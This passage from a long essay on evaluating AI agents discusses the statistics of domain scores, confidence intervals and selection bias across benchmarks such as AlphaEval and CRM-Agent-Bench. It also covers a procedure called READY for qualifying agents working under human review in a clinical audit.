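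The estimates of hours are rough as well. Experts multiplied the language model's figures by factors from 0.33 to 1.54, and cut the software engineering estimate from 2,458 hours to 946. The published totals are also inconsistent, since that cut alone is 1,512 hours but the paper reports a reduction of only 820 hours for the whole benchmark.

Dollar weights are worse than the plain average for spotting a weak domain. If the best agent had got every résumé task wrong, its average would have dropped by 6 points but its share of the dollar value by only 0.4 points. The weights reflect which tasks the benchmark contains and how long each takes, so a recruitment firm would have to use its own costs instead.

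### Different levels, similar rankings

Lu and colleagues argue that rankings depend on the domain, citing GLM-5's scores of 66.43 in procurement and 52.46 in software. These scores don't show how GLM-5 ranked in either domain, and the average pair also scored lower in software.

The models' ranks change from one domain to another. Among the six models tested in Claude Code, GLM-5 came second in procurement and fifth in software. Only 4.3 points separated third place from fifth in software, which had 11 tasks, so some of that drop may be luck. Kimi K2.5 moved further, from last in procurement to second in both healthcare and research.

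The top model did not change with the domain. Opus 4.6 came first in all six domains among the models run in Claude Code. Across all 14 pairs of model and scaffold, it also had the highest score in every domain, in one scaffold or another. In Codex, however, it came last of four models in finance. A company free to choose its scaffold could have picked Opus 4.6 for any of the six kinds of work.

Across all 84 scores (14 pairs in six domains), about 58% of the variation comes from differences between domains and 22% from differences between the pairs' averages. The remaining fifth is a mixture of luck and pairs' strengths and weaknesses in particular domains.

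A single ability can also explain part of the remaining fifth. The one-ability equation gives each domain its own slope, which is the number of points a pair's score there tends to rise when its average is one point higher. In these results, the slope is 2.4 in procurement but only 0.4 in human resources. These slopes account for about half of the remaining variation, so one ability, with a level and a slope for each domain, fits about 90% of the variation in the scores. This figure slightly overstates the fit because each pair's average includes the scores it is used to explain.

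AlphaEval is good evidence that an average hides how well an agent does in each field, but much weaker evidence that agents have separate abilities for separate fields. Someone who trusts general scores for ranking agents could accept nearly all of its results.

### How precise the domain scores are

To check how far scores vary by chance, Lu and colleagues ran the best pair three times. They report 95% confidence intervals, but the printed intervals are simply the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For three runs, the usual formula is

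95% interval = mean ± 4.30 × standard deviation / √3 = mean ± 2.48 × standard deviation

The correct intervals are about two and a half times as wide as the printed ones. If results are normally distributed across runs, an interval of the printed width would contain the true mean about 77% of the time.

| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Mean | Printed interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 35.91 | 33.8–38.1 | 30.6–41.2 |
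| Procurement | 83.35 | 78.6–88.1 | 71.6–95.1 |
| Overall | 64.41 | 62.6–66.2 | 59.9–69.0 |

The gap between human resources and procurement is still clear after the correction. The order of the best agents is not clear, because Cursor and GitHub Copilot with the same model averaged 61.85 and 61.31, both inside the corrected overall interval. The researchers say that rankings are reproducible across runs, but they report repeated runs for only one pair, which is not enough to show that.

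Even the corrected intervals cover only the variation from repeating the same tasks, and a company will give the agent different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts for this by treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Calculating the standard error as if every task were pass or fail gives an upper limit, because partial credit usually makes it smaller. For the best pair, that limit is 14.5 points in human resources and 7.8 in procurement, so the standard error of the difference between the two domains is at most 16.4 points. The observed difference of 47 points is nearly three times as large, which is hard to explain by an unlucky choice of tasks. Under the same pass-or-fail assumption, the 14-point difference between healthcare and human resources could easily be due to chance.

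The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, but some of these are closely related. Twenty of the 23 procurement tasks involve choosing electronic cards to meet a set of requirements. An agent with a good method for one may have a good method for all of them, in which case 20 passes provide much less information than 20 passes on unrelated tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* analyzed two popular tests and found that accounting for related questions could make standard errors more than three times as large. The procurement score is mainly evidence about this one kind of purchase, and provides little evidence about negotiating with suppliers or managing contracts.

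Weighting the scores for one company makes them more relevant but can make them less precise. The standard error is at most about 12 points for the recruitment firm's score of 44, compared with at most 5 for the overall average, because 80% of the weight falls on 11 tasks. For the purchasing firm, it is at most 6.5 points, because procurement has more tasks and the agent's score there is closer to 100.

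### When a domain score is worth reporting

Educational testers have long faced the same problem with subscores, the separate marks for parts of an exam. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show that a subscore needs enough questions and must be sufficiently distinct from the other subscores. Several exams in use reported subscores that did not meet these requirements. By the same standard, AlphaEval's three domains with 11 tasks each have few questions to support a separate score.

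A benchmark's subject categories do not necessarily measure distinct abilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions in eight subject categories. They used the results of 29 models to estimate each model's general ability, then looked for patterns in the results that general ability did not explain. If chemistry were a separate ability, for example, models that did better on one chemistry question than their general ability predicted should tend to do so on others.

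They found almost no such pattern. Questions from the same subject were barely more closely related than questions from different subjects, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. A simulation with the same number of models showed that the method would have detected clearly distinct abilities, but it could have missed small ones. Rankings also varied between subjects slightly more than a single ability predicts.

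This is evidence against reading a high chemistry score as a special talent for chemistry. It is weaker evidence against domain scores for agents, partly because multiple-choice questions do not require tools or long chains of work. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues tested whether models differ in their strengths, but domain scores can also show a company that a whole field is hard for every agent. In AlphaEval, the low human resources scores would be useful to a recruitment firm even if all 14 pairs had finished in the same order in every domain.

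To guard against scores that look impressive or alarming by chance, Burnell and colleagues recommend using many varied test items, choosing the categories in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons. AlphaEval takes its domains from O\*NET, an existing classification, which at least makes it harder to choose boundaries that produce a striking result.

### How failures differ between domains

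Lu and colleagues also studied about 130 results in detail to find out why agents failed. The causes differed greatly between domains, which supports separate reporting in a way that the scores alone cannot. The researchers used their own judgement to categorise the failures, so the categories are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

In clinical trials, an agent that took the wrong date as Day 1 then miscalculated the date of every later visit. Some trials also require that a first adverse event be recorded, a second lead to a change of dose, and a third take the patient out of the study. Agents handled single events correctly but treated each visit separately, so they never changed the dose or removed the patient.

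Finance reports had a different problem. Their paragraphs could each be plausible but contradict one another, for example by valuing a market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Agents also copied correct figures into the wrong rows or columns. They misplaced about 5% of entries in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100, so a short trial could make an agent look much more accurate than it would be on a full set of accounts.

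In technology research, about 35% of failures came from finding the right subject but not the specific facts or papers. Another 30% came from presenting outdated knowledge as current. For example, Opus 4.6 valued Harvey AI, a legal software company, at about $3 billion without expressing doubt, when the correct figure was $8 billion. Agents also tended to miss bad news. A task on AI start-ups required agents to cover failures, but none of the models reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, because their searches mostly returned announcements of successful funding.

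Software agents built apps that ran but left out specified details, such as swipe gestures. Across domains, some agents did reasonable work in a format that the company's other software could not use.

The résumé tasks show that even a domain score can be too coarse. Agents scored two to three times as high when the criteria were explicit, such as five years of experience with Python, as when they had to judge leadership potential or fit with a company's culture. If the tasks were split evenly between the two kinds and the ratio were 2.5, a domain score of 36 would be the average of about 51 on explicit criteria and 21 on judgement. A company could reasonably consider using the agent to check qualifications while leaving the rest of the decision to its recruiters.

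In procurement, agents tended to optimise cost, performance and power use one at a time, and their solutions cost an average of 26% more than the best combination. More dangerously, when the requirements contradicted each other and no valid purchase existed, most answers proposed a purchase anyway. Under pass/fail grading, an order that costs slightly too much and an order for equipment that cannot meet the requirements both score zero, but only the second leaves the company with equipment it can't use.

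## The case for testing the whole deployment and not the agent alone

Even a score for a single domain, such as procurement or human resources, measures an agent working alone, and companies rarely let agents work that way. Some researchers think even a precise domain score is the wrong basis for a decision, because two agents with the same score in the same domain may need very different amounts of human checking.

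In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues turned this view into a test with a pass mark, called READY (short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment).

### The READY procedure

The test covers one workflow at a time, such as auditing patient records, and has five steps.

1. The company defines success on a single case. This may be the right answer alone, or the right answer reached without forbidden shortcuts.
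2. The agent works through representative cases with known answers, and the testers save a full record of each run.
3. The testers divide the cases into two halves. On the first half, the development cases, they look for the cheapest rule for sending work to people that still reaches the required reliability.
4. They freeze that rule.
5. They apply it to the second half, which played no part in choosing it, and estimate how reliable the agent and the reviewers are together. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on that estimate reaches the target.

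In the simplest kind of rule, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence. The company accepts the result if the confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise a person takes the case. The threshold works as long as right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence don't need to be right 90% of the time.

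The last two steps guard against luck. A rule that looks best on one set of cases will usually do somewhat worse on the next set. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required a rule's estimate on the development cases to be five points above the target. With that margin, 95% of the rules they chose went on to qualify, compared with 46% without it.

### Reliability of the agent and its reviewers

The earlier formula for final accuracy assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. READY allows for reviewers who make mistakes. When people review only finished work, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

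R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

Here c is the share of cases the company accepts without review, so 1 − c is the review rate. The agent's success rate on the accepted cases is a, which may differ from its overall success rate, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The first product is the share of all cases that are right without review, and the second is the share that are right after review.

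Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right. The company accepts the agent's answers in 70 of the 100 cases and sends the other 30 to reviewers, who get 95% of them right. The reviewers then contribute 28.5 successes, whether or not the agent got those 30 cases right. The number of successes among the other 70 depends on which cases the company accepted.

| Agent's confidence | Accepted cases that are right | R |
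|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong perfectly | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0.985 |
| Helps | 63 of 70 (90%) | 0.915 |
| Carries no information | 56 of 70 (80%) | 0.845 |
| Is lowest on cases the agent got right | 50 of 70 (71%) | 0.785 |

The company ends up with 8.5 wrong results per 100 cases when confidence is useful and 15.5 when it is uninformative. In the last row, review makes the results worse. The agent alone would have been right 80% of the time, but the reviewers see only cases it had already got right, and they change one in twenty to a wrong answer. Review raises reliability only if the reviewers do better than the agent on the cases they receive.

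### Sixteen agents on a clinical audit

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried the procedure on *CliniCARE-Bench*, another benchmark from Scale AI. They built its 750 cases from the anonymised records of patients at one academic medical centre. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant blood results, apply the clinical guideline and give one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

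In the READY study, 16 agents each worked through all 750 cases and stated their confidence as a percentage. The researchers used 375 cases for development and the other 375 for qualification. They set a target of 76% and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

On the development cases, the agents alone were right between 65.9% and 75.7% of the time. Their confidence was a weak guide to their errors. Depending on the agent, a randomly chosen right verdict had a 56% to 71% chance of carrying higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. This measure had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12), so a benchmark score did not predict how well an agent's confidence would pick out the cases that needed review.

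Fifteen of the 16 arrangements qualified, but the one using Gemini 3.1 Pro did so by sending every case to a person. The model's stated confidence took only five values across all its cases, and no threshold between them met the requirement. The arrangement using GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and failed because, although its estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the target, the lower bound of 72.5% was below it.

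The study's main example is Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, two agents that a leaderboard would rank as equal. The held-out accuracy rows below are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, development cases | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy alone, held-out cases | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Review rate needed for the 76% target | 29.6% | 39.2% |
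| Agent's accuracy on accepted held-out cases | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Agent's accuracy on reviewed held-out cases | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |

A department with a fixed number of reviewers can process more cases when the agent sends fewer to review. If its reviewers can check 100 cases a day, the department can process about 338 a day with Sonnet 5 and 255 with GPT-5.4. With either agent, more than half of the verdicts sent to review were already right.

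The review rate accounts for only part of the cost, and the study doesn't report any dollar amounts. If each review cost $30, the extra reviews for GPT-5.4 would add an average of $2.88 per case. The two models would then cost the same overall if a GPT-5.4 run cost $2.88 less than a Sonnet 5 run.

### How much accuracy still predicts

The headline figures overstate how evenly matched the two agents were. They were equally accurate on the development cases, which the researchers used to choose the thresholds, so a difference in accuracy can't explain why GPT-5.4's rule required more review. But on the held-out cases, Sonnet 5 was right 282 times and GPT-5.4 260 times, which accounts for part of Sonnet 5's higher final reliability.

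Across the whole group, accuracy was a good predictor of review rate. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between an agent's accuracy on the development cases and its review rate was −0.84. Each additional point of accuracy was associated with about 3.6 points less review. The researchers chose Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 because they had similar accuracy but different confidence signals, so the comparison shows that agents with similar scores can have different review rates, but not how often this happens.

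A single review rate can be noisy, as another pair of agents shows. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, 66.4%, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen's review rate was 61.9% and MiniMax's was only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. It gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, when the target was 76%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

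Companies can also use more than the agent's confidence to choose which cases to review. On the held-out cases, the agents were right 85.6% of the time when they answered yes but only 33.6% of the time when they called a case medically ambiguous. The researchers tested a rule that sent every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person and used a confidence threshold for the rest. They expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, but on average over all targets it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for a confidence threshold alone.

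### How good the reviewers are

No reviewers took part in the READY study. The 90% success rate is an assumption, and the comparison between the two agents depends heavily on it.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review rate, Sonnet 5 | Review rate, GPT-5.4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 27.2 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 20.3 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 3.7 |
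| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 1.6 |

The two agents are almost equal again with perfect reviewers, but good confidence becomes much more valuable when reviewers are weak. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time fall short of the 81% that the rule has to reach on the development cases, so the unchecked verdicts must be right more than 81% of the time.

The checks on the benchmark's answer key provide some evidence about real clinicians. In CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues had three AI systems judge every case and used the majority verdict as the reference. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases where all three verdicts differed. Clinicians also judged a sample of 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict. They agreed with the reference on 64 of those 70, or 91%, close to the assumed 90%.

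That average may overstate reviewers' accuracy on the cases where an agent has low confidence. The clinicians agreed with the reference on all 46 cases where the AI systems had been unanimous, but on only 18 of 24 (75%) where the systems had split. Under the frozen rules, reviewers must be right at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so at 75% only Sonnet 5 would qualify. The 75% comes from only 24 cases, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%. Nobody has shown, either, that the cases on which AI systems split are the ones on which a single agent has low confidence.

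The clinicians may also have had an easier job than real reviewers, because they read three AI reports on each case and didn't search the patient's record themselves. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions.

Disagreement with the clinicians also casts some doubt on the reference verdicts. The AI systems split two to one on 183 of the 750 cases. If clinicians would reject a quarter of those majority verdicts, about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark, are open to dispute. The reliability figures measure agreement with an answer key made mostly by AI. Two of the three models used to make it, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 that the study tested.

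Research on human oversight gives further reasons to measure how well reviewers perform before relying on them. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes overreliance, in which a person accepts an incorrect AI output, and cites evidence that people engage more when checking takes less effort. It also warns that a reviewer may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop the work. Nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

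Reviewers may also get worse after deployment. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), automation can leave people with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle those cases. By the second year, the success rate might then be lower than the one measured in the first month.

### The target and the cases

A target of 76% is low for this workflow. Three of the agents scored 75.7% alone on the development cases, and under the study's assumption, reviewers would reach 90% if they handled every case. A hospital that accepts 76% accepts up to 24 wrong verdicts in 100, compared with 10 under full review. Results under the rules were better than the target, but with Sonnet 5 the hospital would still have accepted 43 wrong verdicts out of 375 without review.

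The savings shrink quickly as the target rises. At a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needs a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needs 59.2%. At 85%, every agent needs more than 90%. Part of that jump comes from the safety margin, because a target of 85% requires an estimate of 90% on the development cases, which is the most the reviewers themselves can achieve. The right target depends on the work and on how much harm errors would cause.

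A stricter definition of success also increases the amount of review needed. About 22% of the 12,000 runs contained a forbidden shortcut, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, Sonnet 5's accuracy fell to 65.1% and GPT-5.4's to 68.3%. GPT-5.4 was now more accurate but still needed more review, at 46.9% compared with 41.6%. The paper's text describes both agents as undeployable under this definition, but both qualify in its results. Two Gemini Flash models did lose all their automation, as their review rose from about 38% to 100%.

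READY assumes that the test cases represent the work the agent will do, but these cases don't represent any hospital's normal workload. The benchmark has 25 audit questions with 30 patients each, deliberately chosen to include a mix of likely yes, no and indeterminate cases. A hospital with a higher share of simple cases might need less review. The random split put patients from the same 25 questions into both halves, so the test provides evidence about new patients but not about new kinds of audit.

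### Limiting the errors nobody checks

Setting the limit on the unreviewed work alone can avoid the need to guess how good reviewers are. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this for a system in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component can revise its answer. Before deployment, experts mark a sample of the answers the system would have released. Their marks determine how high a score must be for release and how many attempts the system gets. Any answer that isn't released goes to a person.

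The method guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate among released answers stays within a tolerance. Cho and Sun tested it on questions about financial reports with a tolerance of 5%. As the experts marked more answers, the share of questions the system could safely answer alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the AI verifier either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.30% of the answers.

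This is a much stricter requirement than the one in the clinical study. Sonnet 5 was wrong on 16.3% of the verdicts that its rule accepted, so it would fail a 5% limit. It qualified under READY because the formula averages those verdicts with the reviewers' better ones. A company worried mainly about undetected errors would want a limit on the accepted cases as well as on the average. READY allows an additional limit on harmful outcomes, but the clinical study didn't use one.

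### What companies running agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 306 practitioners who build agents for real users, concentrating on 86 systems in production or pilot use. It also reports interviews with the teams behind 20 deployments, 14 in production and six in pilots. The research ran from April to November 2025, so it describes practice with earlier models.

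Most of these systems included human checking. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to verify outputs, and 52% used an AI judge. Among 60 deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Scoring an agent working alone would therefore measure a setup that few of these companies used.

Some teams had built a rule similar to the one in the READY study. An AI judge rated the confidence of each response, and experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. One of these teams ran an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. A company could use the random sample to keep estimating the success rate on accepted work (*a*) and see whether the arrangement was getting worse. READY does not cover this kind of monitoring.

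Formal testing was much less common than checking. Only 38.7% of survey respondents compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. A direct comparison was difficult for one human resources agent because it had replaced a mix of software and human procedures. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five built their own benchmarks.

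Without a baseline, a company may know how reliable its agent and reviewers are together but not whether they improve on the old process. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends comparing work done by people, fully automated work, and work in which agents pass selected cases to people. The clinical study covers the last two, using an assumed figure for the reviewers, but does not measure clinicians doing the audits from scratch.

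The survey shows that human checking is normal, but not that it works. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on a few dozen answers.

### Cost and comparability

Testing the whole deployment takes expert time that a buyer doesn't need to spend when using an ordinary benchmark score. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data because their regulated fields had no public test sets. For another team, a standard benchmark was impractical because each client had its own tools and local ways of speaking. Feedback could also be slow, since a wrong insurance decision might show up only as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

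Cho and Sun prove that any method offering guarantees like theirs needs a minimum number of human evaluations, no matter how many times the company runs the AI. They imagine two versions of the same system that produce identical answers and scores, but experts would find an acceptable error rate in one and too many errors in the other. Because the two versions' logs are the same, the company can tell them apart only by having experts judge the answers.

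A READY result is also hard to compare across companies. One bank might count a loan file as a success if the decision is right, while another also requires a complete set of documents. The banks might also differ in their targets, reviewers and costs per review. If both report that they need to review 30% of files, we learn little about which has the better agent. An ordinary benchmark, by contrast, gives every agent the same tasks and grading.

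Chatrath and colleagues reply that much of the evidence already exists. When people review only finished work, testers can run each agent once, save the results and try any number of rules on them. The clinical study used 12,000 saved runs to test 16 agents at 31 targets under five assumptions about the reviewers, which makes 2,480 combinations. A hospital with a different target or different reviewers could calculate its own review rate from the same runs. Testers can also compare agents on a shared benchmark under the same stated assumptions.

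A company that changes its definition of success can regrade the saved runs only if they contain everything the new definition needs. If it changes the model, scaffold or tools, it has to run the agent again. If it adjusts its rule after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out cases with new expert labels. Reusing runs saves computing and makes comparison easier, but it doesn't show how good the company's own reviewers are or how the agent does on the company's own cases.

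Replaying saved runs also stops working when a person steps in before the agent has finished. Suppose a purchasing agent must get approval for a supplier before it negotiates a price. If the buyer rejects the supplier, the agent's later steps change, and a saved run can't show what they would have been. The company therefore has to test each approval rule by running the agent with real or simulated reviewers. READY's formulas allow for review during a run, but Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of it to future work, and their clinical study covers only review at the end.

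## Does the best agent change from domain to domain?

A company that only needs to pick the best agent can rely on an overall ranking if the same agent is best at every kind of work. In AlphaEval, one model led all six domains. But in CRM-Agent-Bench, the set of 555 customer-service and business tasks described earlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first overall but led only one of the nine domains, and an agent ranked 12th overall led the largest domain. Either agents specialise, or scores from small domains are too erratic to rank them.

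### Sixteen agents in nine domains

Banerjee and colleagues at the software company Salesforce released the current version in December 2026. In each task, an agent talks to a user simulated by a language model and works on business records that the testers reset beforehand. In one task, the user asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The agent has to check the transfer and report that there isn't enough money. When the user changes the amount to $50, the agent has to check again and transfer exactly $50.

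A program checks the agent's actions, the details it entered, the order of its steps and the final records, and an AI judge checks its replies. An agent that fails any check fails the task. In 165 of the tasks, some action or change is forbidden. Agents respected these prohibitions 91.2% of the time but passed only 66.8% of the tasks, so most failures came from mistakes in permitted work.

All sixteen agents used the same scaffold and differed only in the model. Their overall success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%, and the top eight were within 2.88 points (16 tasks) of one another.

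| Domain | Tasks | Average success | Most tasks passed | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 125 | 56.35% | 85 | Muse Glimmer 30B |
| Retail | 95 | 81.97% | 87 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Travel | 93 | 77.15% | 78 | Inkling Small |
| Payments | 73 | 87.07% | 70 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 Nano |
| IT service | 66 | 84.66% | 63 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Onboarding | 41 | 90.24% | 39 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
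| Field service | 23 | 88.04% | 23 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Marketing | 21 | 87.50% | 21 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Sales | 18 | 85.76% | 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Muse Glimmer 30B ranked 12th overall and 15th in retail, but first in customer support. GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tied for last place at 64.32%, but GPT-4.1 Nano passed 77 retail tasks and 40 support tasks, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning passed 70 and 52.

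Choosing a different agent for each domain would have helped a company fairly little. The best results in each domain add up to 484 tasks, compared with 464 for Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, a difference of 3.6 points. Six of those 20 extra tasks are in customer support. Even this small gain is an overestimate, because it assumes that the company knew in advance which agent would do best in each domain and that none of those agents came first by luck.

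### How much luck a domain score contains

The same standard-error formula as for AlphaEval's domains gives these figures for CRM-Agent-Bench:

| Score | Tasks | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, overall | 555 | 83.6% | 1.6 points |
| Muse, customer support | 125 | 68.0% | 4.2 points |
| Average agent, sales | 18 | 85.8% | 8.2 points |

A single sales task is worth 5.6 points, so failing one can drop an agent several places. Muse's lead in customer support is also small when counted in tasks. It passed three more than Claude Opus 5 (2.4 points) and six more than Gemini 3.8 Flash (4.8 points).

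### Why the winner is probably overrated

Just as an agent's best field score tends to overstate its ability, the top score among sixteen agents is likely to be partly luck.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on the 18 sales tasks is weak evidence that it is the best agent for sales. Suppose all sixteen agents were equally good at sales and each would pass 85.8% of such tasks in the long run. If their results were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them passed all 18 tasks. The top score would average 98%, 12 points above the agents' true pass rate.

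A similar calculation casts doubt on Muse's first place in customer support. The top thirteen of the sixteen agents averaged 60.4%. If all thirteen were equally good and their luck were independent, the highest score would be about 67.7% on average, close to Muse's 68.0%. But the agents took the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised all their scores together. That left less room for one agent to pull ahead by luck, so some of Muse's lead may be real.

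In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias without assuming independent luck. They repeatedly drew a random subset of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on it, and measured how much higher the winner scored on that subset than on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess for the top model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

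On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. They placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order they could not determine from the 500 tasks.

They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

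Other things being equal, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If the leader's score is 0.9 points too high on 500 tasks, it would be about 1.8 points too high on 125 and 4.7 on 18. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes mathematically how the bias builds up. The bias grows while several models have similar scores and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead. In CRM-Agent-Bench, no agent is clearly ahead in any domain.

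### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Agents tend to fail the same hard tasks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed 104 of the 555 tasks, including 65 that both failed. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared about 19. A direct comparison of two agents can remove the effect of this shared difficulty by counting only the tasks that one passed and the other failed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 50 tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed, and Opus passed 45 that Flash failed. The other 460 tasks show nothing about which is better. If b and c are the two counts and n is the total number of tasks, then

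standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For these two agents, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points with pairing, compared with 2.2 points if their scores are treated as unrelated. Even with the smaller error, Flash's lead of 0.9 points is only half a standard error. Banerjee and colleagues ran an exact test of the 50–45 split and got a p-value of 0.682, which means two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about two times in three.

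Flash led Opus in all three runs of the full benchmark, by 0.90, 3.24 and 2.55 points, so its lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky run. It could still be due to a lucky set of tasks, because all three runs used the same 555.

Muse's three-task lead over Opus in customer support is too small to be significant under the same exact test. The lowest possible p-value is 0.25, which would require Muse to have passed every support task that Opus passed, plus three more. Muse's six-task lead over Flash could give a p-value as low as 0.03, but only if Flash passed no support task that Muse failed. If Flash passed one such task, the p-value would be 0.07.

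### Do the domains rank agents differently?

Rank correlations use the results of all sixteen agents, not just the winners, and the repeated rounds show how high a correlation to expect. The overall rankings from each pair of rounds correlated at 0.869 to 0.934, so the order changes somewhat even when the benchmark and agents stay the same.

A domain has far fewer tasks than the whole benchmark, so its ranking should agree less well with others even if agents have no specialities. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates by how much:

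reliability of a part = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between repeats of the whole benchmark, about 0.91 on average, and k is the part's share of the tasks. Retail has 17% of the tasks, which gives it a reliability of 0.63, and the remaining 83% have a reliability of 0.89. If both parts measured the same ability, their rankings of the agents should correlate at about √(0.63 × 0.89) = 0.75.

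The published results allow this comparison for every domain:

| Domain | Tasks | Rank correlation with all other tasks | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 125 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Retail | 95 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Travel | 93 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Payments | 73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| IT service | 66 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Onboarding | 41 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Field service | 23 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
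| Marketing | 21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sales | 18 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

All nine correlations are below 0.869, but much of the shortfall comes from the small number of tasks. Retail and travel have the largest unexplained gaps. With sixteen agents, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither gap is conclusive. The expected values are also somewhat too high, because repeated rounds on the same tasks don't account for chance differences in which tasks the testers chose.

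The agents' scores are also close together. Among the top thirteen agents overall, all but Muse passed between 77 and 87 retail tasks. Passing a few more or fewer tasks can therefore move an agent many places in the ranking without mattering much to a buyer.

Except for Muse, the agents rank much the same in customer support as in the other domains. Without Muse, the correlation between customer support and the other tasks rises from 0.73 to 0.93, as high as the correlation between two rounds of the whole benchmark. Muse may be a real specialist in customer support. It and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed 352 of the 430 tasks outside customer support, but Muse passed 85 support tasks and Haiku passed 70. That 12-point difference is about twice its standard error, ignoring that both agents attempted the same tasks. It would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted it before seeing the scores.

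### Combining the domain score with the overall result

A buyer can use partial pooling to combine the domain score with the average, giving the domain score more weight when it comes from more tasks. The earlier example that combined a measured score of 40 with a prediction of 60 was a simple case of this.

pooled estimate = w × domain score + (1 − w) × predicted score

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

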